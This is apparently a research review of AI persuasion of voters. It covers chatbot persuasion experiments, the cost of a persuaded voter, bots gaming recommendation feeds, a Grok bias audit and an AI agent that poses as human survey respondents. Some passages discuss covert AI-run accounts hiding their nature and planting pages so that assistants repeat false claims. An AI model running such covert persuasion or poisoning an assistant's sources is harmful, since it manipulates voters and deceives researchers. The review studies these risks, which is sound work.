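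*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, in an experiment with about 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 election. A chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Americans probably moved less because they already knew so much about Trump, although the study did not test that explanation.

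According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, about one in 25 respondents in the United States and one in 10 in Canada and Poland said they had changed how they intended to vote. These shifts are large for a single conversation, but people reported their intentions right after hearing one side.

### Comparisons with advertisements and experts

Waldron describes the 3.9-point shift as about four times the effect of traditional advertisements, but the figure for advertisements came from separate experiments. Two studies by a group at Yale tested both in the same setting and reached different conclusions.

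Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, studied 10,417 people and found that two Claude models were about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with newer models and 19,145 people. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for an advertisement, and moved opinion on the minimum wage by 14 points, compared with about 6.

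The immigration result is the more reliable of the two because a technical fault replaced the minimum-wage advertisement with a blank page. For the minimum wage, the researchers instead used an estimate from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples. Both comparisons were between a video of 30 to 60 seconds and a conversation in which the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words, so some of the AI's advantage may come from having more of the participant's time.

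*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders who also held conversations with participants. The participants did not learn whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and canvassers from a British fundraising company. The best persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

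| Persuader | Approximate effect on agreement |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 5 points |
| Professional canvassers | 7 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7 points |
| Elite debaters | 8 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 10 points |
| AI limited to human speed and length | 10 points |
| AI without limits | 13–14 points |

The limited AI is the most relevant to AI-run accounts. The unlimited AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. An account that sent strangers 300 words within a second would soon be recognized as automated. When the researchers made the AI write about 50 words and wait as long as a debater would, participants rated it as more human-like, but its effect fell by about 4 points and it did no better than the coached debaters. An AI-run account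 that hides what it is may therefore have to give up its advantage over a skilled person in each conversation, though it could still hold thousands of conversations at once.

The experiment ended in May 2026 and used models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models may be more persuasive, but a limit of 50 words per message would apply to them too.

### Personal information, hidden identity and groups of agents

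Tailoring arguments to each person added little to AI's persuasiveness in the experiments with 707 issues. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, and the Zurich experiment found only a small difference between personalised and generic replies. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Salvi and colleagues, which studied personalised debates with GPT-4, among work suggesting that AI can match or exceed ordinary people at persuasion, but this does not establish how much the personal information contributes.

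Hiding that a chatbot is an AI seems to make little difference to its persuasiveness once a conversation has started. In the 2025 Yale study, half of the chatbots claimed to be human. Their persuasive effect differed from that of the other half by 0.00 on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.06, while the chatbots' overall effect was 0.36. Waldron mentions another study in which an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories even when they thought it was a human expert.

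A reputation for bias may reduce persuasion more than a label does. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that GPT-4.1, arguing for the views of most academic economists, was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Labels could also affect whether people reply to an account at all, which experiments cannot measure when every participant has agreed to a conversation.

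The large experiments all tested one AI talking to one person, but an operator can send ten accounts to the same discussion. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews research on whether people conform to groups of machines. People did not conform to robots in one experiment but did in another, and in a third, children conformed but adults tended to resist. People who watched a robot persuade another agent changed their liking for a topic more than people the robot addressed directly. Two AI-run accounts could stage such an argument for an audience, with one pretending to change its mind. Evidence from robots is a poor basis for estimating how well that would work on social media.

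### Opinions and actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions. To sign, the 14,779 participants had to enter their names and email addresses on a website, and those who gave up halfway did not count as signers. Conversations with an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

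The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. That is too few combinations to conclude that the effects are uncorrelated, since the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.55. But the researchers also found that opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who did. An AI-run account could therefore increase a campaign's signatures or turnout without changing many beliefs, and a survey of opinions would not detect the increase.

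### How long the effects last

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on British issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | 1 month | About a third |
| Yale study, average of three immigration questions | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Same Yale study, share supporting in-state tuition | 5 weeks | About 38% |
| Newer models on British issues | 5–10 months | 14% |

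The two Yale figures come from the same people, so how much of an effect persists depends partly on how researchers measure it. If a chatbot moves someone just past the midpoint, she can later slip back below it and no longer count as a supporter, even though she still agrees more than she did at first.

The figure for 5–10 months comes from the study with expert persuaders. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. About a third of participants did not answer the later survey, but adjusting for this did not remove the AI's advantage.

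These follow-ups also help with an objection to the whole design, which is that participants may guess which answer the researchers want and give it out of politeness. Hackenburg and colleagues reasonably argue that politeness would be unlikely to last for months. It could still explain some of the effect that disappears, however. If so, the first survey overstated how much participants were persuaded, and a larger share of the real persuasion lasted than the decline suggests.

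Nearly all of this evidence is about the effect of a single conversation. An account that contacted the same person every week might keep the effect from fading, or the person might get tired of it and block the account.

### What "the effect of talking to an AI" means

Everyone who watches a campaign advertisement sees the same thing, but two people who talk to the same chatbot receive different treatments, because a conversation depends on what both sides say. Fresh and Shin (2026) explain in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* why this makes the effect of a conversation hard to define, even in a perfectly randomised experiment.

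They distinguish several effects that researchers often treat as one:

- The assignment effect is the difference between assigning people to one condition and assigning them to another, whatever happens in the conversations.
- The policy effect is the difference between two sets of rules for the AI. A policy includes the model, its instructions and its settings.
- The message effect is the difference one message makes at a given point, after the same exchange up to then.
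- The conversation effect is the difference between having one complete conversation and having another.

In symbols, the policy effect is

$$\tau_\pi=\mathbb{E}[Y_i(\pi)-Y_i(\pi')]$$

where $Y_i(\pi)$ is person $i$'s opinion after talking to an AI that follows policy $\pi$, and $\pi'$ is the policy of the comparison chatbot. Random assignment is enough to estimate this, provided the policy stays the same throughout. Most of the figures above are effects of this type. They are averages over thousands of different conversations.

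Randomly assigning people to talk with an AI is not enough to estimate the effect of the conversation itself, because participants influence how long it lasts. Suppose half of the AI's partners are curious and half are hostile. The curious ones talk for ten turns and their beliefs move by 6 points, while the hostile ones leave after two turns and do not move. The average effect of being assigned to the AI is 3 points, but a researcher who compared long conversations with short ones would conclude that eight more turns add 6 points. The hostile people might still not have moved, or might have moved the other way, if the AI had kept them talking.

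The same problem affects explanations of why AI persuades. In the 2026 Yale study, people changed their opinions more in conversations where the chatbot urged them to take action, and less in conversations where it argued with them. Chen and colleagues warn that neither association is necessarily causal. A chatbot may suggest signing a petition only after the person has started to agree, and argue only with people who resist.

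The evidence on facts is stronger, because Hackenburg and colleagues randomly chose which models were told to use them. However, that instruction may also have changed the tone and length of the messages. The effect of limiting the AI's speed and message length is just as hard to interpret, because the limit also reduced the average number of checkable claims from 37 to 12, and any of these three changes could have made the AI less persuasive.

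Fresh and Shin suggest moving the randomisation inside the conversation. At the third turn, for example, software could randomly choose between a statistic and a personal story. Comparing the two groups would measure the effect of that choice at that point, among people who were still talking. It would not measure the effect of statistics in general, because the same words can seem helpful in a friendly exchange and patronising in a hostile one.

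The requirement of a stable policy is particularly hard to meet for AI-run accounts. An operator who rewrites the instructions whenever they fail has no fixed policy, so an estimate from September may not apply in October. Fresh and Shin also restrict their definitions to conversations between two parties, but on a public platform other people can join in, and many more may read without replying.

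### From an experiment to an electorate

Researchers in these experiments pay people to talk to the AI, so everyone in the persuasion group encounters it and nearly everyone pays some attention. A covert campaign has to achieve both. A simple model of its average effect on a population is:

$$\text{average effect}=\text{effect of a conversation}\times\text{share reached}\times\text{share of those who engage}\times\text{share of the effect that lasts}$$

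The figures below are illustrative. The effect of a conversation is a change in the share of people who support something.

| Scenario | Effect of a conversation | Reached | Engage | Lasts | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small campaign | 3 points | 5% | 20% | 40% | 0.012 points |
| Small campaign, AI twice as persuasive | 6 points | 5% | 20% | 40% | 0.024 points |
| Large campaign | 3 points | 50% | 50% | 40% | 0.3 points |
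| Large campaign, many months before the vote | 3 points | 50% | 50% | 14% | 0.105 points |

In a country with 5 million voters, the small campaign's effect of 0.012 points is 600 people, and the large campaign's effect of 0.3 points is 15,000. Doubling the AI's persuasiveness doubles the effect, but the large campaign's greater reach and engagement multiply it by 25. Applying the experimental result to the whole electorate without adjusting for reach and engagement would give 1.2 points, 100 times the effect of the small campaign.

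Even this calculation assumes that the people who engage would respond as the participants did. In the example with curious and hostile people, an account might get replies only from the curious ones, in which case the right figure would be 6 points instead of 3. Or it might get replies mainly from people who already agree with it, as the Russian trolls mostly did in 2016. If the effect on those people were 0.5 points, the small campaign's average effect would fall to 0.002 points.

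Paid volunteers may also differ from other voters in how they think. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people who enjoy thinking hard were harder to persuade, but that expertise in physics, logic or probability did not clearly make a difference. A sample with the same education levels as the electorate could therefore still be easier or harder to persuade.

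The model also leaves out interference between people, which could raise or lower the total, and competition between campaigns. If both sides use equally persuasive accounts, many people could change their minds while the number of people on each side barely changes. Some of the time people spend with an AI also replaces time with a newspaper or a candidate's advertisement that might have persuaded them of the same thing.

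### What a persuaded voter costs

In the 2025 Yale study, Chen and colleagues tried to include the cost of getting people's attention. They spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. They also ran a second set of advertisements that offered people $1 to take part, and calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, a website for paid surveys.

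For each method, they divided the cost of a contact by its lasting effect. They assumed that a conversation produced 5 more supporters per 100 people after a month, as in their experiment. For video advertisements on YouTube, they assumed that the real effect was only 1% of the experimental one, because viewers at home are less attentive.

| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
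|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements with $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because the comparison assumes that 1% of an advertisement's experimental effect would survive in the real world. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts Chen and colleagues asked. The median was 14%, which would put the cost of an advertisement at about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. The researchers did not discount the chatbot's effect, although someone who writes one message and leaves has had much less of a conversation than the typical participant in their experiment. They acknowledge both choices. "Persuaded voter" is also a generous term, since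 the experiment measured support for an immigration policy, and people can change their minds about a policy without changing their vote.

Their figures on scale depend less on these assumptions. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If 130 million American adults saw it and responded at the same rate, about 1.1 million would have conversations and 57,000 would be persuaded. Even with the full experimental effect, the average effect among those who saw the advertisement would be 0.04 points.

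Newer models would improve these numbers somewhat, but they would not make more people click. In the 2026 study, the immediate effect on the same immigration question was about 50% larger, which would cut the cost per persuaded person by about a third if the effect lasted equally well.

### Does attention limit the risk?

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused too much on how persuasive messages are and too little on how many people see them. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) goes further and predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, since most people will continue to consume little political news. The 0.9% response to the Meta advertisement supports this view, as does the low engagement with most of the covert campaigns that companies have disclosed.

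However, this limit could weaken if operators did not have to pay for attention. Running the model cost an estimated $0.05 per conversation, or $1 per persuaded person. The other $73 in the first Meta campaign was spent on getting people's attention. An AI-run account can avoid buying advertisements by replying to people who are already discussing a subject. Its operator still needs working accounts and has to avoid removal, but if enough strangers answered, a conversation could cost far less than $3.68.

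Chen and colleagues raise a different possibility in their 2026 paper. As people come to rely on AI assistants for political information, whoever controls an assistant could use it to persuade them without having to attract an audience, because users would start the conversations themselves. This could be a serious risk, but it comes more from the companies that run assistants, or anyone who takes control of one, than from networks of false accounts.

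Current evidence suggests that getting people's attention is the main limit on how much AI-run accounts can persuade. The experiments leave little doubt that models can change opinions in a conversation, but a large effect on an electorate would also require millions of people to have such conversations, preferably shortly before the vote. A small average effect can still matter in a close election, such as the one in Romania where about 0.03% of the votes separated second place from third.

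The least certain number in the calculation is the share of people who would answer an AI-run account and keep talking. People on r/changemyview had asked for arguments, so the Zurich accounts had an unusually willing audience. The Meta advertisement was openly for a chatbot, which may have put off people who would have replied to an apparent human. Neither figure applies to a stranger's reply under an ordinary political post, where the share could be ten times higher or lower than 0.9%.

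## Effects that pass through recommendation systems

Automated accounts can affect people who never see anything the accounts write. A recommendation system is a program that predicts which posts each user will respond to and puts those posts near the top of the user's feed. Its predictions depend on the likes, replies, reposts and follows of everyone on the platform. If the program counts a bot's like the same as a person's, bots can change what other users see.

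### How bots can change a stranger's feed

Suppose a real person posts the false claim that the government has already decided to ignore the referendum result. Normally about 50 people would see the post. But 200 bots like it within a few minutes, so the recommendation system shows it to 5,000 people. Some of them like it too, and by evening 100,000 people have seen it, none of whom has seen a post by a bot.

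Bots can also change the system's predictions about whole groups of users. If thousands of bots like both gardening videos and posts with the claim, the system may start showing the claim to gardeners. Removing the bots would not immediately undo this, because some gardeners may already have followed accounts the system recommended.

Trending lists, which show topics that are suddenly getting more attention, are easiest to manipulate when a topic is obscure. If a hashtag usually gets 200 posts an hour, 1,000 bots that each post once in an hour would multiply its traffic by six. The same bots would add only 2% to a hashtag with 50,000 posts an hour. Once a hashtag is on the list, people who see it there will write more posts, some just to ask what it means. A researcher who counted the posts a day later might find that people wrote nearly all of them, even though bots got the hashtag onto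 the list.

### Why comparing exposed and unexposed people misses the effect

Suppose 20% of people would believe the referendum claim without bots. The bots' likes push it into most people's feeds, which raises belief to 22% among everyone. The bots also post the claim themselves, which raises belief by one more percentage point among the 5% of people who see those posts.

A study that compared the two groups would find that 23% of exposed people and 22% of unexposed people believe the claim. It would report an effect of 1 point on the 5% of the population who were exposed, or 0.05 points averaged over everyone. The true average is 2.05 points, about 40 times as large. The panel studies of Russian trolls would miss the 2 points that reached everyone, just as they would miss the effect of news coverage.

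This is a case of interference. A bigger sample would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the 1-point gap more precise. Hiding the bots' posts from a random half of users would not help either, because the bots' likes would already have changed the feeds of both halves.

### One bot among 100 simulated people

Much of the research on this route uses agent-based models, which are simulations of many simplified people, called agents, who follow set rules. Researchers can rerun the same simulation without the bot and directly observe what would have happened in its absence. But the results apply to real people only if the rules describe how real people behave.

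Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian (2022), in *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction*, simulated 100 agents with opinions between 0 and 1. The average opinion was 0.5, and a single bot always held an opinion of 0.8. Each of the 100 steps worked as follows:

1. The recommendation system showed each agent one opinion that another agent or the bot had expressed. It picked the opinion that she was most likely to engage with, judging by everyone's past engagement. For the first ten steps it picked at random.
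2. The agent engaged or did not. She was more likely to engage with an opinion if it was close to her own or far from the neutral 0.5, and distance from neutral had four times the weight.
3. If she engaged, her opinion changed from $T$ to

$$T_{\text{new}}=\frac{T\,O}{T\,O+(1-T)(1-O)},\qquad O=0.5+0.2\,(E-0.5)$$

where $E$ is the opinion she saw. An agent at 0.5 who engages with the bot's 0.8 moves to 0.56.

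The bot shifted the average opinion by more than 10 percentage points, and individual agents' opinions by 11 to 15 points. Only about two agents engaged with the bot in each step, so Pescetelli and colleagues concluded that most of its influence was indirect.

That conclusion is stronger than the simulation supports. Two agents engaging with the bot at each step adds up to about 180 engagements over the 90 steps with recommendations, an average of nearly two per agent, so much of the population may have engaged with the bot at some point.

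The simulation also provides little evidence that the bot worked by changing the recommendations. The system used only the distance between two opinions, and it learned how steeply engagement falls as that distance grows. The slope averaged −4.86 without the bot and −4.08 with it, a statistically significant difference. But any negative slope ranks the closest opinion first, so both values would produce the same feed. The bot's opinion probably spread mostly from agent to agent, which Pescetelli and colleagues also describe as a cause. To measure the recommendation system's contribution, they could have added runs with the bot present and the feed still random. A real system uses far more information than distance, so bots might well change its rankings, but this model cannot show by how much.

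The size of the shift also depends on the rule for changing opinions, which treats every encounter as new evidence. An agent at 0.6 who engages ten times with others who also express 0.6 ends up at 0.77, despite learning nothing new. A small push from the bot can therefore grow as agents agree with each other. If agents averaged their opinions instead, she would stay at 0.6. Pescetelli and colleagues report that the bot also had an effect under other rules, but acknowledge that their findings are specific to the settings they chose.

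### Bots on both sides

A second model has a feed closer to Twitter's. In *Promoting a Leader or a Cause?*, Stukal and Philippov (2022) simulated a network with two political leaders, ordinary users and bots that belonged to a leader. The feed ranked tweets partly by how many people had already seen them and how many followers the accounts that posted them had. The bots could tweet, follow people at random to gain followers in return, or do both.

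When only one leader had bots, the tweets that people read moved towards that leader's ideology, and the shift grew with the share of bots. When both leaders had bots, the shift disappeared. People also retweeted a leader less when that leader had bots, because the bots' tweets took up space in the feed.

Users' opinions never change in this model, so it describes only what they see. Still, it suggests that bots that change feeds a lot in one election could hardly change them in the next if the other side then has bots too.

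### Why a quiet bot might do better

In *The strength of weak bots*, Keijzer and Mäs (2021) argue that bots can spread a belief further if they have few contacts and post rarely. They placed 144 agents in a ring and connected each one to its 12 nearest neighbours. Every agent had three beliefs, with three possible versions of each. One bot had fixed beliefs, including one that nobody else held at the start.

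At each step, one agent or the bot told a contact one of its beliefs. The chance that the contact adopted it equaled the share of beliefs the two already had in common. For example, the chance was 67% if they agreed on two beliefs out of three, and zero if they agreed on none.

This rule makes an active bot less effective. Suppose a bot talks to Anna so often that she adopts all three of its beliefs. If she then has nothing in common with her friend Ben, he stops listening to her. A quieter bot might change only one of her beliefs. She still agrees with Ben on the other two, so he has a 67% chance of adopting the new one when she mentions it.

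Keijzer and Mäs varied how many agents the bot could contact and how often it sent messages, testing 100 combinations. Their regression implies that about 94% of agents eventually adopted the new belief when both were lowest, and about 56% when both were highest. The pattern remained when agents sent messages to all their contacts at once and when the researchers rewired the network.

Those checks changed who talked to whom but kept the rule that people with nothing in common never influence each other. If such people influenced each other even slightly, Ben might eventually listen to Anna, and the active bot would lose its disadvantage. The model also runs until no more beliefs can change, and Keijzer and Mäs note that the weak bot may take longer, which would matter if the vote were soon. Their model has no recommendation system, but they point out that personalised feeds make people hear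 more from others like themselves, a condition their result depends on.

The 2024 review *A new sociology of humans and machines* describes chain reactions like these as the way bots influence public opinion. The simulations are evidence only that bots could influence opinion this way, because nobody has checked whether the chains form at the predicted rate on a real platform.

### Bots that make people go quiet

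In a 2019 model by Ross and colleagues, bots change what people are willing to say but not what they believe. The model uses the "spiral of silence", a theory from the 1970s that people keep quiet when they think most others disagree with them. *The influence of community structure on opinion expression* (Cabrera, Ross and colleagues, 2021) explains the 2019 model's rules and uses them in its own model.

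Each agent is permanently for or against something. She speaks only if her confidence is higher than her tendency to censor herself. After each step, her confidence rises or falls with the balance of opinion among the neighbours who are speaking:

$$\delta=\frac{\text{neighbours who agree}-\text{neighbours who disagree}}{\text{neighbours who agree}+\text{neighbours who disagree}}$$

If six neighbours agree with her and four disagree, $\delta$ is 0.2 and she becomes more confident. If three bots join the four who disagree, $\delta$ becomes −0.08 and her confidence starts to fall. Once she stops speaking, her neighbours no longer count her, so some of them may fall silent too.

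In a simulation of a highly polarised network, bots that made up 2–4% of accounts could be enough to change which opinion dominated in two out of three cases, depending on the bots' position and how densely people were connected. The side that fell silent could even be the majority. But the population starts almost evenly divided, so a small influence can decide the outcome. In Cabrera and colleagues' version, which had no bots, the smaller side nearly always fell silent if fewer than about 30% of people supported it. Dividing the network into loosely connected communities protected minorities, because they could still be in the majority locally.

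A confidential survey would show no effect of these bots, since no agent changes her mind, but a count of public posts would show a very large one. The posts could later influence beliefs if people use them to judge what is normal, but modeling that would require another rule. *The Sound of Silence in Social Networks* (2024) shows how much the choice of rule matters. In one of its models, a vocal minority gained disproportionate influence over public discussion. In the other, agents came to agree privately but kept taking different positions in public.

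### A small bias applied to everyone

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, May 2026) studies AI that edits or explains people's posts. It does not cover bots, but its mathematics also applies to a feed that slightly misrepresents other people's opinions.

They first asked nine language models to improve posts on contested topics without changing the meaning. The models still tended to move the posts in one direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The researchers then used a standard model of opinion change, in which everyone keeps some attachment to her original opinion:

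$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda\,x_i(0)+(1-\lambda)\sum_j W_{ij}\,f(x_j(t))$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion at time $t$, between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is the weight she gives to her original opinion. $W_{ij}$ is the influence that person $j$ has on her, and $f$ is the AI's change to the opinion that $j$ expressed. In the simplest version, the AI moves every opinion part of the way towards a fixed point $\nu$:

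$$f(x)=m\,x+(1-m)\,\nu$$

The AI then acts like an extra friend of every user who never changes her mind. If everyone has the same $\lambda$ and, for example, friends influence each other equally, the average opinion finally shifts by

$$\text{final shift}=\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)}\times\text{one-off bias}$$

where the one-off bias is the average change that $f$ makes to people's original opinions. The final shift can be larger because people repeat opinions that the AI has already influenced, and the AI then moves them again. For example, with $m$ = 0.9, $\nu$ = 1 and an average original opinion of 0.5, the one-off bias is 5 points. The final shift depends heavily on how stubborn people are.

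| Weight on original opinion ($\lambda$) | Final shift in average opinion |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24 points |
| 30% | 9.5 points |
| 60% | 3.1 points |
| 90% | 0.5 points |

In simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom used the AI, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. This was the highest ratio in any setting they tried, and it applies to people who change their minds easily. The researchers cite experiments that support the basic model, but most people are probably less flexible about abortion than about a new phone. For firmly held opinions, the network could shrink the bias instead of amplifying it.

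### What happens when researchers change real feeds

Experiments on real feeds can measure effects on attitudes without assuming a rule for how people change their minds. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, instead of the usual ranking. This considerably changed the amount of political content they saw and made them use the platforms less, but it had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) summarises another of the Meta studies, in which showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources also had no measurable effect on attitudes.

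Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a possible reason. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching it off as well as on.

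The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and fewer posts from traditional media. People who switched to it became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy questions and current events (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than people who kept the chronological feed to consider the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Zelenskyy positively. They did not become more hostile to the other party or change which party they supported. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on attitudes.

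Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm's influence persists because people follow the accounts it shows them. Those who switched to the algorithm were 3.7 points more likely to follow a conservative account, and people kept following such accounts after the algorithm was turned off. This explanation is plausible, but people who had chosen the chronological feed also differed from the start from those using the algorithm. The chronological users may be unusually sensitive to politics or to algorithms, so turning the algorithm on might have affected other users less.

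Other researchers have changed the ranking of particular posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,256 people on X before the 2024 election. Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For a week, the extension moved those posts down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's.

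*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a longer experiment, tested five alternative ranking programs on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. Four of the programs were designed to reduce polarisation. The table compares the experiments' effects on feeds with their effects on attitudes. "Degrees" are points on a 0–100 scale of warmth towards the other party.

| Experiment | Change in the feed | Change in attitudes |
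|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020: chronological feed | Large change in political content | None detected |
| X, 2023: algorithm switched on | More conservative posts, fewer from traditional media | 0.12 SD more conservative; no change in polarisation |
| X, 2023: algorithm switched off | The reverse | None detected |
| X, 2024: fewer hostile posts | Exposure down 91.2% | 2.11 degrees warmer |
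| X, 2024: more hostile posts | Exposure up 23.1% | 2.48 degrees cooler |
| Three platforms, 2024: alternative rankings | Five different changes to posts or comments | Polarisation down 0.03 SD |

The effect on attitudes was not proportional to the change in the feed. Before the intervention, Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw an average of about 17 hostile posts a day. Seeing about 15 fewer changed their attitudes roughly as much as seeing about four more, but in the opposite direction. The margins of error are wide, about 2 degrees either way, so the true effects could differ considerably. The added posts also agreed with the participant's own side, which may have made them more effective. Northeastern University, describing the version published in Science in 2025, gives about 2 degrees for both effects.

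### What the feed experiments imply about bots

These experiments show roughly how much a change in ranking can affect attitudes over weeks or months, but not how much of the ranking was due to bots. If bots had caused a tenth of the difference between X's two feeds in 2023, and attitudes responded in proportion, bots would have accounted for about 0.012 SD of the shift in attitudes. Nobody knows whether a tenth is close to the true share, and Piccardi and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that attitudes respond in proportion.

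Even the full 0.12 SD is only a rough upper limit. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that a chronological feed still contains posts that other users found through the algorithm and shared. If bots promoted a post and its readers shared it, the post could reach people with either feed, and the comparison would miss part of the effect. The algorithm may also have influenced which accounts people followed years earlier, and switching feeds for a few weeks does not reverse that. A future campaign could also distort the ranking more than bots did in 2023.

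The results may also depend on timing. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used past retweets to simulate a switch to the chronological feed. The simulated switch increased engagement in about a third of the months and reduced it in the others. Seven weeks in the summer of 2023 might therefore not represent X in general, although the simulation concerned engagement, not attitudes.

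### Audits with test accounts

Researchers can also study a feed without recruiting users, by opening test accounts and recording what the platform shows them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes AI-run accounts that browse both X's algorithmic feed and its chronological one. For each account, the researchers compare how common a type of post is in the two feeds. If political posts make up 12% of the algorithmic feed and 10% of the chronological one, the algorithm has amplified them by 20%.

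Because each account uses both feeds, differences between accounts cannot distort the comparison. However, an account's activity in one feed may change what X shows it in the other, a limitation noted in the study. Audits also measure only what people might see. They can show that an algorithm favours one side, as earlier research did for right-leaning posts on Twitter before Musk bought it, but they cannot show whether bots are the reason. Bots may have influenced the posts in both feeds, and real users' preferences could produce the same tilt.

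### When an AI makes the recommendation

Some automated accounts recommend things to people directly. *People are Strange when you're a Stranger* (2014) describes an early example from November 2011, in which a bot on a social network sent users public messages suggesting people they might connect with. Of the 361 users who made at least one new connection in the next 36 hours, 52% followed the bot's suggestion. Suggestions based on users' data worked at least twice as well as random ones.

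The 52% leaves out everyone who received a message and made no connections. If the bot had written to 3,000 people, for example, the success rate would have been about 6%. Some of the users might also have found the same people without the bot. Still, the result suggests that a bot can change whom people hear from, even if it never mentions politics.

AI assistants now do something similar on a much larger scale. X's "Explain this post" feature uses the AI model Grok to add context to a user's post. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced the feature with X's published instructions and asked Grok about 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. They repeated each request five times, which produced 1,170 statements, and used another language model to classify the statements.

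Grok agreed with posts supporting abortion rights in 35% of its statements and opposed them in 10%. With posts opposing abortion, it agreed in most of its statements and disagreed in 4%. After adjusting for repeated requests, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to agree with the anti-abortion posts (95% interval 9 to 38). They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The bias was no longer statistically significant without the guideline to provide "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives.

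A single sentence in the instructions can therefore change the context that every reader of a post receives. The audit did not test whether reading Grok's statements changed anyone's opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite experiments in which people who wrote with a biased AI assistant expressed different opinions without realising it, but what people write with an assistant's help may differ from what they believe. The persuasion experiments with chatbots are better evidence that an assistant can change opinions. However, their participants had a whole conversation, while someone who reads a three-sentence note may barely notice it.

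Bot operators may be able to influence Grok's sources, even though they cannot edit its instructions. In the audit, Grok could search both X and the web before answering. If 1,000 accounts posted the same false claim in different words, or a group of websites published it as news, Grok might find the claim and repeat it. The French advertising agency's roughly 70 fake news sites got little visible engagement on social media, but an assistant could quote such a site to people who had never heard of it.

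To find out whether planting content works, researchers would have to ask an assistant the same questions with and without the planted pages among its search results. If the false claim appeared in 2% of answers without the pages and 12% with them, the pages would have raised that rate by 10 percentage points. The effect on beliefs would be smaller, because only some users would ask a relevant question and only some of those would believe the answer. A survey might not detect it at all, since people who got the claim from an assistant would have no reason to report contact with a bot.

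## What surveys can show when some respondents may be machines

Many of the belief measures in this field come from online surveys, often of opt-in panels that anyone can join to earn small payments. Software can join too, so a study of how bots change people's beliefs may count some programs' answers as people's.

### An AI agent that answers surveys

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent built to complete online surveys. A language model chooses each answer, and a second program enters it, imitating a person's typing and mouse movements. For each survey, the model receives an invented identity, including an age, income, state and party. It also receives a record of its earlier answers so that its later ones are consistent with them.

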